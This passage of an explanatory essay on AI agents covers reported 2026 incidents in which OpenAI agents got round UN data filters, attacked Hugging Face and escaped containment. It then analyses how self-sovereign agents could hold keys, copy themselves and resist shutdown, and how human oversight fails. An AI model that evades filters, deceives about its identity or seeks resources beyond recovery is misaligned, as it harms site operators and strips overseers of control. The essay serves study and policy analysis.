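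Between April and June 2026, OpenAI agents sent more than 16,000 requests to the public data site of the UN's trade and development agency, according to a report by Rowan Howard-Jones described in GeekWeek's *AI OpenAI obeszła zabezpieczenia ONZ. Wykonała ponad 16 tys. zapytań*. The agents' job was to look up public information. When a filter blocked some of it, they changed their methods until they got past the filter, and there is no sign that anyone told them to. The security expert Alex Stamos considered this on the edge of hacking, but mainly very aggressive automated downloading.

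The story explanation fits this case poorly, because looking up trade statistics involves no villain, deadline or threat of shutdown. The agents tried another route, as the first explanation predicts. Unclear instructions could still be the cause, since a filter doesn't give a reason for blocking something and an agent might treat the block as a technical fault. Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation for other cases GeekWeek mentions, in which agents created false email addresses or declared that they weren't bots.

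On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of them public. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI answered that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If that is true, the behaviour is less likely to be peculiar to one company's model.

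Eighty incidents are enough to show that the Hugging Face incident wasn't a one-off. But the rate is unknown, because nobody has published the number of runs they came from. Eighty in a thousand runs would be similar to the AI Security Institute's result, while 80 in a million would be a thousand times rarer.

### When the role comes with real tools

The actions in all these incidents were real, whatever produced them, and Mitchell's warning about bank accounts applies even to a system that is only role-playing. According to the California complaint, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage from the July attack. The team would have had the same work to do if the agents had only been playing a part.

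Whether an agent was role-playing matters very little for assessing harm that has already happened, but it matters more for preventing further harm. If agents misbehave because a situation resembles a story, developers can remove the dramatic cues and train on different stories, and an agent doing routine work such as ordering steel should be fairly safe because it meets few such cues. If the cause is unclear instructions, developers can write clearer rules. An agent that pursues an outcome is harder to deal with, because it may look for ways round each new barrier, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

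Role-play isn't necessarily safer, however. A system that disables its off switch to finish a job has no reason to resist shutdown once the job is done, but one playing a vengeful machine might do damage that serves no purpose.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers could first change the story while keeping the consequences the same. They could send the purchasing agent either a threat of replacement or a routine maintenance notice, with the same hours offline and the same orders at risk. They could then keep the threatening email but tell the agent that all its orders had already gone through. An agent that interfered only to get the orders placed should now leave the off switch alone, while one that was continuing a story might still tamper with it.

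In a more specific experiment, researchers could rerun the test from the Hugging Face attack in a properly sealed environment and tell half the agents, truthfully, that nobody will check how they got the flag. If the agents were mainly trying to pass, the ones told this should submit the flag as soon as they have it and never look for the grader. Giving another group only solvable tasks would show how much of the behaviour depends on having no honest way to succeed.

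Earlier versions of the same model could also help distinguish goals from role-play. Social Europe's essay claims that training had reinforced the agents' hacking and coordination, which would explain why they rebuilt their message board so soon after OpenAI wiped it. If the behaviour was rare in a model that had only learned from text, and became common as training rewarded passing scores, that would point to a learned goal. If it was just as common before the rewards began, stories in the text would be the better explanation.

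Outside researchers may soon be able to check whether the behaviour of AI agents shows goals or role-play. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI is giving Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to intermediate versions of its models and to training data. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

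In any of these tests, the agent might recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's blackmail study suggests that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it thinks the situation is real. Records from ordinary work, including the number of uneventful runs, would avoid much of this problem.

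## Whether an AI system could hold resources that no person can take back

OpenAI's agents took credentials and computing power in July 2026, but people could still cancel the credentials and switch off the computers. A bank, a landlord or a court can usually take back most other resources too. Cryptocurrency is the clearest exception, since anyone or anything with the right secret number can spend it.

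### One key or three

A bank account is an entry in the bank's records, so the bank can freeze it or reverse a payment. A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger with copies on thousands of computers. Those computers accept a payment if it has a valid signature made with a private key, a long secret number. They don't check whether a person made the signature.

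Suppose the manufacturer sets up a wallet with three keys, any two of which can authorise a payment. The purchasing agent gets one and the finance director keeps two. The agent can propose a payment but can't make one without the director, while the director can empty the wallet without the agent. If the director loses one key, neither can spend without the other.

Now suppose the wallet has only one key, which the agent generated and no person has seen. The company may still legally own the money, but only the agent can spend it.

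Even then, somebody might be able to get the money back, because whoever operates the computer the agent runs on may be able to copy the key from its memory. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which is supposed to prevent this. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, Hu and Fangting (2026) explain that an agent can keep its keys there so that not even the person who deployed it can extract them. But researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by tampering with the hardware, so the protection depends on how well the manufacturer engineered the chip.

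People could also change the ledger. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about $50 million. Most of the network then switched to a version of the ledger that returned the money to investors. Hu and Fangting mention the case to show how hard this is, since it took a contested change to the entire network. The case also shows that people can take back funds without the holder's key if enough of them agree to do so. Stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the dollar, are easier to control because the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them.

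If the director switches off the only computer that holds the key, the company and the agent both lose the money for good. The money is then beyond human control, but no machine controls it either. An agent has irrevocable control of its money only if people can neither recover the key nor stop the agent.

### The four properties of a self-sovereign agent

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine what an agent would need to keep itself running. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources it needs to operate, and plans and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human involvement. Such an agent has four properties: operational independence, resource autonomy, persistence and adaptive capability.

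Operational independence means doing tasks without a person watching in real time, and agents can already do this. Qu and colleagues point to a project in which Anthropic's agents, with very little human guidance, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer.

Resource autonomy means getting, managing and spending enough resources to keep operating without a fixed human sponsor. Agents can already spend money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) notes that several conventional payment companies also let agents make purchases for customers, though a bank can still refuse those payments. The evidence that agents can earn money is much weaker. Qu and colleagues cite one person's LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built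 from real freelance projects, on which the best agents completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. That figure is from 2025 and newer agents probably do better, but it is far below what an agent would need to support itself.

An agent has persistence if it can move, copy or restart itself on different computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tested the skills this requires. Models could already rent computing power and do many of the other steps, but they struggled to pass providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. These results are old for this field, and because they cover separate skills, they can't show that any model could have completed the whole process.

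The fourth property, adaptive capability, means switching strategies or tools when circumstances change. Agents do this within a task, as OpenAI's agents did when filters blocked them. According to Qu and colleagues, getting an agent to keep modifying itself over months is an open problem, because a change that fixes one thing often breaks another.

They accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but think one is possible in the near term. Their definition is also weaker than irrevocable control, because it requires only that no single actor can easily shut the agent down. A cloud company, a payment firm and a police force might still be able to do it together.

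None of this requires an agent to rebel. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that keep the objective their developer gave them, such as earning steady revenue, and assume that the models aren't conscious. Someone could launch such an agent to make money and then lose interest in it.

### How long the money would last

An agent that spends more than it earns survives for as long as its savings last:

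days of operation = reserves ÷ (daily costs − daily earnings)

Suppose an agent has $9,000. It pays $24 a day to run its model, about the dollar an hour one company reports for a cheap system, and another $16 a day for hosting, software and fees. If it earns $10 a day, it loses $30 a day and lasts 300 days. If it earns $30 a day, it lasts 900 days, and at $40 it can continue indefinitely, at least on average. The blogging agent's $200 a week would fall $80 a week short of these costs, so the $9,000 would last a little over two years.

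Copying itself would protect the agent against the loss of one computer, but each copy would have to cover its own costs. Ten copies that each lose $30 a day would use up the same $9,000 in 30 days. If an agent can't cover its costs, copying itself makes it harder to shut down but also makes it run out of money sooner. Qu and colleagues note that a group of copies persists only if new ones start faster than people remove old ones.

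An agent's success rate isn't enough to determine whether it can break even. If it completes one job in 40 and each attempt costs $5, it must charge $200 per completed job and have clients who will keep hiring it after 39 failures. Qu and colleagues complain that researchers lack good tests that measure revenue and costs together.

A rich donor could remove an agent's need to earn money. With $10 million and no earnings, the agent in the example could pay its bills for about 685 years. The first agents to last a long time may therefore do so because of a gift rather than skill at business.

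Bankruptcy might not stop an AI agent permanently. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction, and that anyone could revive it decades later by sending it money, if the blockchain is still running.

### What the existing projects have shown

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became famous in 2024 after the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. This shows that people will give money to an AI system they find entertaining, but it is little evidence of whether an AI system can earn money from customers who want something done.

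Spore.fun, which also launched in 2024, went further by giving agents their own wallets and social media accounts. The agents issue tokens to pay for their operation and produce successor agents. According to Hu and Fangting, an observational study of the project recorded agents surviving and dying out under real market pressure, exploiting quirks of the platforms they used, and producing descendants that behaved differently from one another. Hu worked on that study and is plainly fascinated by artificial life, but the claims are fairly modest and the project's transactions are public.

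Spore.fun is decent evidence that agents can hold and spend money with little supervision, but poor evidence that they could support themselves for years, because of where the money came from. Qu and colleagues say that most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically meme coins, which are tokens that people buy as a joke or a gamble. That income could end if one platform changed its rules, or if buyers got bored, since part of the tokens' appeal was that an AI had issued them.

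The claims for Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, were much larger. Its developers said they had created an AI that could earn its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human intervention, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. To support this, they would need to publish how many agents started, how much money each began with, and how many were still covering their own costs six months later without new funding. A few surviving agents wouldn't be enough evidence, because if thousands gamble on volatile tokens, some will make money by luck.

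### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, distinguishes between rogue and sovereign AI agents, which people often confuse. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he calls the agents that attacked Hugging Face rogue because they acted without any human's knowledge or approval. He does not call them sovereign, because their weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. As a last resort, somebody could have found those computers and shut them down.

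An agent can also be sovereign without being rogue. For example, an agent with no owner might pay for its own computing by translating manuals and break no laws. Nobody would need to stop it then, but it would be hard to stop if it began stealing from its clients.

Dean Ball thinks sovereign agents are inevitable and may not need new abilities. He says that some people, a few of them wealthy, have told him they intend to release such agents, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation can't be dangerous. He expects competition to push down the price of online odd jobs until agents barely cover their costs, which would lead some of them into crime. He says he is very uncertain how many there would be, because self-employment might not pay very well for an AI system.

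His claim of inevitability is the weakest part of his argument. Somebody will very likely try, given what people have told him, but whether an attempt lasts depends on costs and on how people respond, and he treats both as open.

In June 2026 the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3) published a survey by more than two dozen researchers from Cornell Tech, Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and elsewhere, according to the University of Bern's announcement, *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO* (2026). The survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), calls agents that people can't shut down "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents." It says that someone might deploy such an agent intending it to persist, or that an ordinary service agent might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. It calls the possible harms severe and warns that even an agent with a benign purpose could do damage, because the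 rewards used in training often fail to capture what people wanted.

The same researchers found that a crypto wallet automates an AI agent's transactions without making the agent independent, according to *Crypto wallets do not make AI autonomous, IC3 study warns*. This seems right, because the purchasing agent with the only key still stops when the manufacturer switches off its server.

In November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Ben Hayum's report *Sovereign Agents*. It begins with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests that summer. According to Digi24, Hayum calls those agents "persistent" and reserves "sovereign" for agents that secure their own survival without human supervision. He sees three ways an agent could become sovereign. Someone might tell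 it to survive, its task might be so long or difficult that it never ends, or it might conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to carry out its mission. Only the third depends on instrumental convergence.

Hayum warns that if sovereign agents managed to build resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, there would be no way left to stop them. The title of Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) omits that condition, which matters because most of his recommendations aim to prevent it. He wants developers and government agencies to test for sovereign agents in secure environments, and new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. He also wants people who release such agents to be liable for the damage.

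Hayum and Dean Ball disagree about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can stop an agent that uses its private model by refusing to serve it, but an open-weight model can run on any suitable hardware. Hayum wants the United States to lead an international effort to limit the release of open-weight models. Ball thinks no such rule would solve the problem and that people may need more of these models to defend themselves. Limits can't take back models that people have already downloaded, but they could keep the most capable models away from sovereign agents for a few years, which might help a good deal.

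### Chips, electricity and people willing to supply them

Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a capable AI model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Dean Ball thinks this is the only limit inherent to AI on agents copying themselves. He expects people will have to create most of the others.

The limit is quite strict at present. Another report on CNAS's website describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026. A sovereign agent would have to compete for rented capacity with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It would also need technicians to replace failed parts, power companies to supply electricity, and someone to accept its money. If every data centre refused to host it, it would stop running, however much money it had.

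But every host would have to refuse, and would have to know what it was hosting. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could spread across companies and countries, so central control would make such agents rarer without eliminating them. The history of malicious software partly supports this. In January 2021 police in eight countries took down Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malware, and by November it was back. But Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it, and its software ran unnoticed on ordinary office computers. An agent that needs racks of costly chips is easier to find, at least until good models can run on cheap hardware.

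Physical dependence therefore makes it unlikely that an agent could soon have fully irrevocable control. It gives less protection against an agent that could be stopped only if many companies or governments with other priorities cooperated. People could still take the resources back, but they might be unwilling to make the sacrifices required.

### Owning things without being a person in law

A key gives an agent control of tokens, but most valuable things aren't tokens. To buy and keep a warehouse, an agent needs a seller who will deal with it, a registry that will record the sale and a court that will evict trespassers. No country's law treats an AI system as a person that can own property or make contracts in its own name. An agent that wasn't acting for a human or a company would have no right to the warehouse and could not sue a thief who emptied its wallet.

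Courts look for the people responsible instead. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge let a claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers. Holding developers responsible works less well when an agent has run for years, changed its own methods and produced copies, since the developers may be hard to identify or long gone. Qu and colleagues therefore consider a limited legal identity for agents, which would let courts sue and fine them and require them to carry insurance, without giving them human rights. Because they worry that developers would use this identity to escape blame, Qu and colleagues would keep some liability for anyone who helped deploy the agent or profited from it.

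The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a legal entity that could own property, make contracts and be sued, with AI systems making its decisions. A-corps are meant partly to solve the problem of identifying AI agents, which can copy themselves, split up and merge. Someone defrauded by an agent may be unable to tell which one did it, but could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets.

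Salib and Goldstein have also argued that letting AI systems own property and make contracts could make people safer, because a system that can gain from trade has less reason to fight. Carlsmith's conditions for a rational takeover attempt support this. In the earlier example, a system that valued its best peaceful alternative at 80% of a successful takeover needed a chance of success above 80% for an attempt to be rational. If secure property raised the value of the peaceful alternative to 90%, the system would need a chance above 90%.

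The objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. At present, anyone who wants an AI system to run a business has to keep at least a few people formally in charge. A-corps would remove that requirement, and courts and police would protect the A-corps' property. A-corps could also accumulate wealth faster than people do, since an AI manager needs no pension or holiday home. Suppose an A-corp and a family business each start with $1 million and earn 8% a year. The A-corp reinvests everything, while the family spends half of its earnings. After 50 years the A-corp has about $47 million and the family about $7 million.

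A legislature could require A-corps to pay out their profits to human shareholders, tax them heavily or limit how long they can exist. Such rules would address much of the objection while in force. But a government that came to depend on revenue from A-corps might find the rules hard to keep, for the same reasons that apply to any state that depends on AI profits.

American company law may already allow an entity with no people in it. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that the founder of a limited liability company could bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave. Other lawyers doubt that this would work for long. A model statute that many states have adopted in some form generally dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. A court could also dissolve the company, which is the main advantage of any legal entity over a secret key. The manufacturer's agent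 would be much easier to deal with if its money belonged to an A-corp with a registered address.

Registration only helps if the register is accurate. Hu and Fangting imagine a 2035 rule requiring every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and heir. In their story, an agent satisfies the rule by inventing a person. It buys identity documents, hires people to sit for the biometric checks, and inherits itself when its real owner dies. The story shows why a name on a form would be poor proof that a person was in control, though it isn't evidence that an agent could do this.

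### What would show that nobody could take the resources back

An agent may have run for years with its own wallet only because no one tried to stop it. Its control would be shown to be irrevocable only if someone with the authority to stop it made a serious attempt and failed. For example, a court might order the agent's funds seized, the hosting companies and token issuers that received the order might comply, and police in several countries might shut down every copy they could find. If the agent were still paying for computing from the same wallet a year later, without gifts from supporters, that would be strong evidence of irrevocable control.

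Investigators would also have to rule out a human with a copy of the key. The ledger shows that a payment had a valid signature, but not whether software or a person signed it. A swindler would have good reason to claim that an unstoppable machine had the money. The best evidence against a hidden human would be a sealed chip that outside experts had examined, together with payments that followed the agent's own recorded decisions.

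No published case comes close to an AI system holding resources that no person can take back. Truth Terminal and Spore.fun haven't faced a coordinated attempt to shut them down, and the Hugging Face attackers never left OpenAI's hardware. A more useful early sign would be a series of smaller failures, such as a hosting company closing an agent's account and finding the next day that the agent had moved elsewhere without anyone's help.

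## When human oversight stops working

Human oversight is people's ability to notice, understand, correct and stop what an automated system does. A court, for example, can seize an agent's money only after somebody has noticed a problem. Oversight can fail even when a person still signs every form. It often fails for mundane reasons, such as a reviewer having 200 more cases to get through that day.

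### More decisions than anyone can read

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent now makes 1,000 decisions a day, and the company employs one person to review them. At two minutes each, she can look at 240 in an eight-hour day. If 5% of the agent's decisions are wrong, it makes 50 mistakes a day, and about 12 of them will be among the decisions she sees. If she spots 60% of those, she catches about seven, and the other 43 go through. In general:

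share of errors caught = share of decisions reviewed × share of errors noticed

Here that is 0.24 × 0.6, or about 14%.

The company could hire four more reviewers to check every decision, but they would still miss 20 mistakes a day. Or it could tell its one reviewer to speed up. She could check all 1,000 decisions at just under 29 seconds each, but if she then spotted only one mistake in ten, she would catch five a day, fewer than before.

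Choosing carefully which decisions she sees helps more. If the agent flags the 240 decisions it is least sure about, and 30 of the 50 mistakes are among them, she catches 18. She still misses the mistakes the agent makes confidently, because it doesn't flag them.

Sometimes there is too little time for any review. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software that a technician had failed to install on one of its eight servers. In about 45 minutes the firm made more than four million trades it hadn't intended and lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Knight's managers had every right to stop the trading, but they couldn't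 work out what was wrong fast enough. (The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the Hugging Face attack also came too fast for anyone to read.)

### Results the reviewer cannot check

A reviewer with two minutes may notice that an AI agent has ordered too much copper, but can't tell in that time whether a 60-page contract is worse than the one the agent turned down. A reviewer in this position tends to judge the work by whether it looks right, and training the agent can make its bad work look better.

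In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model in a common way, by rewarding answers that human judges would be likely to approve of. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether its answers were correct. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 18 percentage points for computer programs and 24 points for questions about a long text. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Engineers with an afternoon and a good set of tests would presumably do better, so the result applies mostly to hurried review, which is the kind a busy company is likely to do.

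From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which benefit claims to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand but received no explanation of the scores. One factor in the scores was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded back everything a family had received because of a small paperwork error. The government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021.

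The model was only part of the problem. The wrongful accusations began years before it, and officials applied an all-or-nothing repayment policy that courts long upheld. But the manual review was supposed to be a safeguard, and an official who doesn't know why a family was flagged as suspicious can hardly notice that the reason is bad.

People can sometimes judge work they couldn't do themselves if they have help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% without a debate. The result is encouraging, but the debaters could support their claims with quotations that software had checked against the story. There may be no such text to quote when judging whether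 a steel contract will turn out well.

### Trust that grows with good results

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. When its suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

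As a system becomes more reliable, its remaining mistakes can become harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the purchasing agent improved until only 0.5% of its decisions were wrong, the reviewer would come across about one mistake a day and might well stop expecting any.

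The company would still be better off, because even if she caught nothing, five mistakes a day would go through instead of 43. Weak oversight of a reliable system can be safer than strong oversight of an unreliable one, as long as no single mistake could be ruinous, such as one that empties the company's bank account.

People also defer to AI when no employer has asked them to. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers some of whom work at Anthropic, used software to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude chatbot. It looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs or value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of badly distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

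Some users asked the chatbot 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say to a romantic partner, and appeared to send its words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

One in 1,000 is a low rate, but at that rate a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 such conversations. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person did next. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't claim to know why. Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

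The most worrying finding for oversight in *Who's in Charge?* is that users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Companies use such ratings to train chatbots and measure customer satisfaction. If people like being told what to do, their approval is poor evidence that they are still in charge. The paper allows that many people may simply want to defer, which would be harder to fix than a flaw in the chatbot.

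### Skill that fades when people stop using it

A reviewer can catch mistakes only if she knows what good work looks like, and she may lose that knowledge once a machine does the work. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

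A fall of six percentage points is large, and these doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study wasn't randomised. The centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those that used AI, so tiredness might explain some of the difference. The doctors may also have used AI for different kinds of patients than those they examined without it. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors find more adenomas while using such tools, so a hospital could find more overall while its doctors became worse at working alone.

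Losing a skill matters for oversight only if somebody would need it to notice a mistake or take over. *Who's in Charge?* says people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS haven't been disempowered. A colonoscopist's ability to spot adenomas does matter, because the doctor has to decide whether a spot the AI highlights is a growth and notice any growth the AI misses.

The purchasing department faces a slower version of this problem. Its current reviewer spent ten years buying steel before the department started using the agent. Her successor will have learned the job by watching the agent, and may assume that whatever it normally does is correct.

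### When stopping costs more than carrying on

A reviewer who sees and understands a problem may still be unable to afford to stop it. Suppose the agent's undetected mistakes cost the manufacturer $200,000 a month, and switching it off would halt production for two months at a cost of $30 million. The mistakes would take more than 12 years to cost as much as the shutdown, so a sensible finance director would leave the agent running. If the company had kept enough buyers on staff to limit the cost of a shutdown to $3 million, the same mistakes would justify one after 15 months.

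Organisations often don't know these costs until something breaks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. No AI agent caused the crash, and engineers had a fix within hours, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. To recover from a similar failure, a company that also relied on an agent for its decisions would need people who remembered how to make those decisions.

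### Nobody whose job it is to stop it

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare, shows how oversight can fail even when the system is simple. From 2016 the government compared the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply old payslips, it spread the annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then honestly claimed benefits while out of work would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing. The government then demanded the benefits back.

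Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year, and they often contacted employers to check. The automated scheme could start that many cases in a week, largely because it dropped the human investigation and left the people who received the letters to prove that they owed nothing. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

Too many cases and too little checking help explain how the errors began, but not why they continued for more than three years. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging had no proper legal basis. A tribunal member ruled against it in 2017, and the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The department did not concede in court until November 2019. A royal commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal."

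The flaw was simple enough for any bookkeeper to explain, so better explanations of the software wouldn't have helped much. Many officials had the authority to stop the scheme but wanted the savings, and the people who saw the problem couldn't overrule them. This supports the view that the people behind automated systems hold the power. It also suggests that oversight could fail more easily with more complex systems, because officials who ignore an obvious error can more easily ignore a subtle one.

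When responsibility is unclear, the blame can also fall on whoever is nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, but Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors did not charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but people are known to be bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention.

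### How experts rate the loss of human agency

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, so participants could change their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The experts rated 24 risks, including "loss of human agency", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce people's control.

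The experts didn't place it among the five most severe risks. They estimated a 5% to 10% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, assuming governments and organisations take practical, affordable precautions. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

These numbers are best read as a measure of concern. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than most. The category is also so broad that it could include both a lonely teenager who relies on a chatbot and a government that can't function without its software.

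The experts' comments are more informative about how oversight might fail. One feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they couldn't turn them off to find out what had gone wrong. The experts still disagreed about who is responsible after three rounds of discussion, so a hospital or a steel buyer can't be expected to know. One held the user primarily responsible because the user chooses to delegate, while another blamed the developers of general-purpose AI because their designs determine how much control people keep.

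On average, the experts gave companies that deploy AI a responsibility score of 4.2 out of 5 for this risk. But when Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies, they found that only four, all in the information sector, acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk of AI. The others may be managing the risk without publishing anything about it, but outsiders can't tell whether they are.

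In aviation and medicine, as in AI, the public bears risks that engineers and manufacturers are responsible for preventing. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that those industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make up for this, but that similar arrangements for AI are "nascent or absent".

### Laws that require a human decision

The most common legal answer is to require a person somewhere in the process. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. He found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame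 onto the official who uses it. Green would require an agency to show, before using a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to let the public review the evidence.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still contest the result and demand that a human step in.

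Suppose the 1,000 daily decisions in the earlier example were about job applicants instead of steel. To involve a person in all of them, a company could have its reviewer spend 29 seconds on each. She would catch five mistakes a day instead of seven, so the company would look more compliant while its oversight got worse. European regulators have tried to prevent this by saying that token gestures don't count and that reviewers must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. These are improvements, but a regulator would still need evidence of what reviewers do.

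Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not limit how many decisions one person may review, and the ability to stop a system is of little use if doing so would close a factory for two months.

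These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but they could also lose the staff who know how to work without AI in that time. The Act might not have covered Robodebt at all, because a formula that divides annual income by 26 is probably too simple to count as AI.

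California has banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone, according to CBS News's *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026). This at least gives a worker a human decision to challenge. How much the ban protects workers will depend on what counts as a human decision. A manager who signs off on 50 dismissals in a morning, looking only at the software's recommendations, exercises very little judgment.

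### Where automation helped and people took back control

Automation can also improve decisions without weakening oversight. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, AI scored the scans first, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk ones while two read the high-risk ones. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work.

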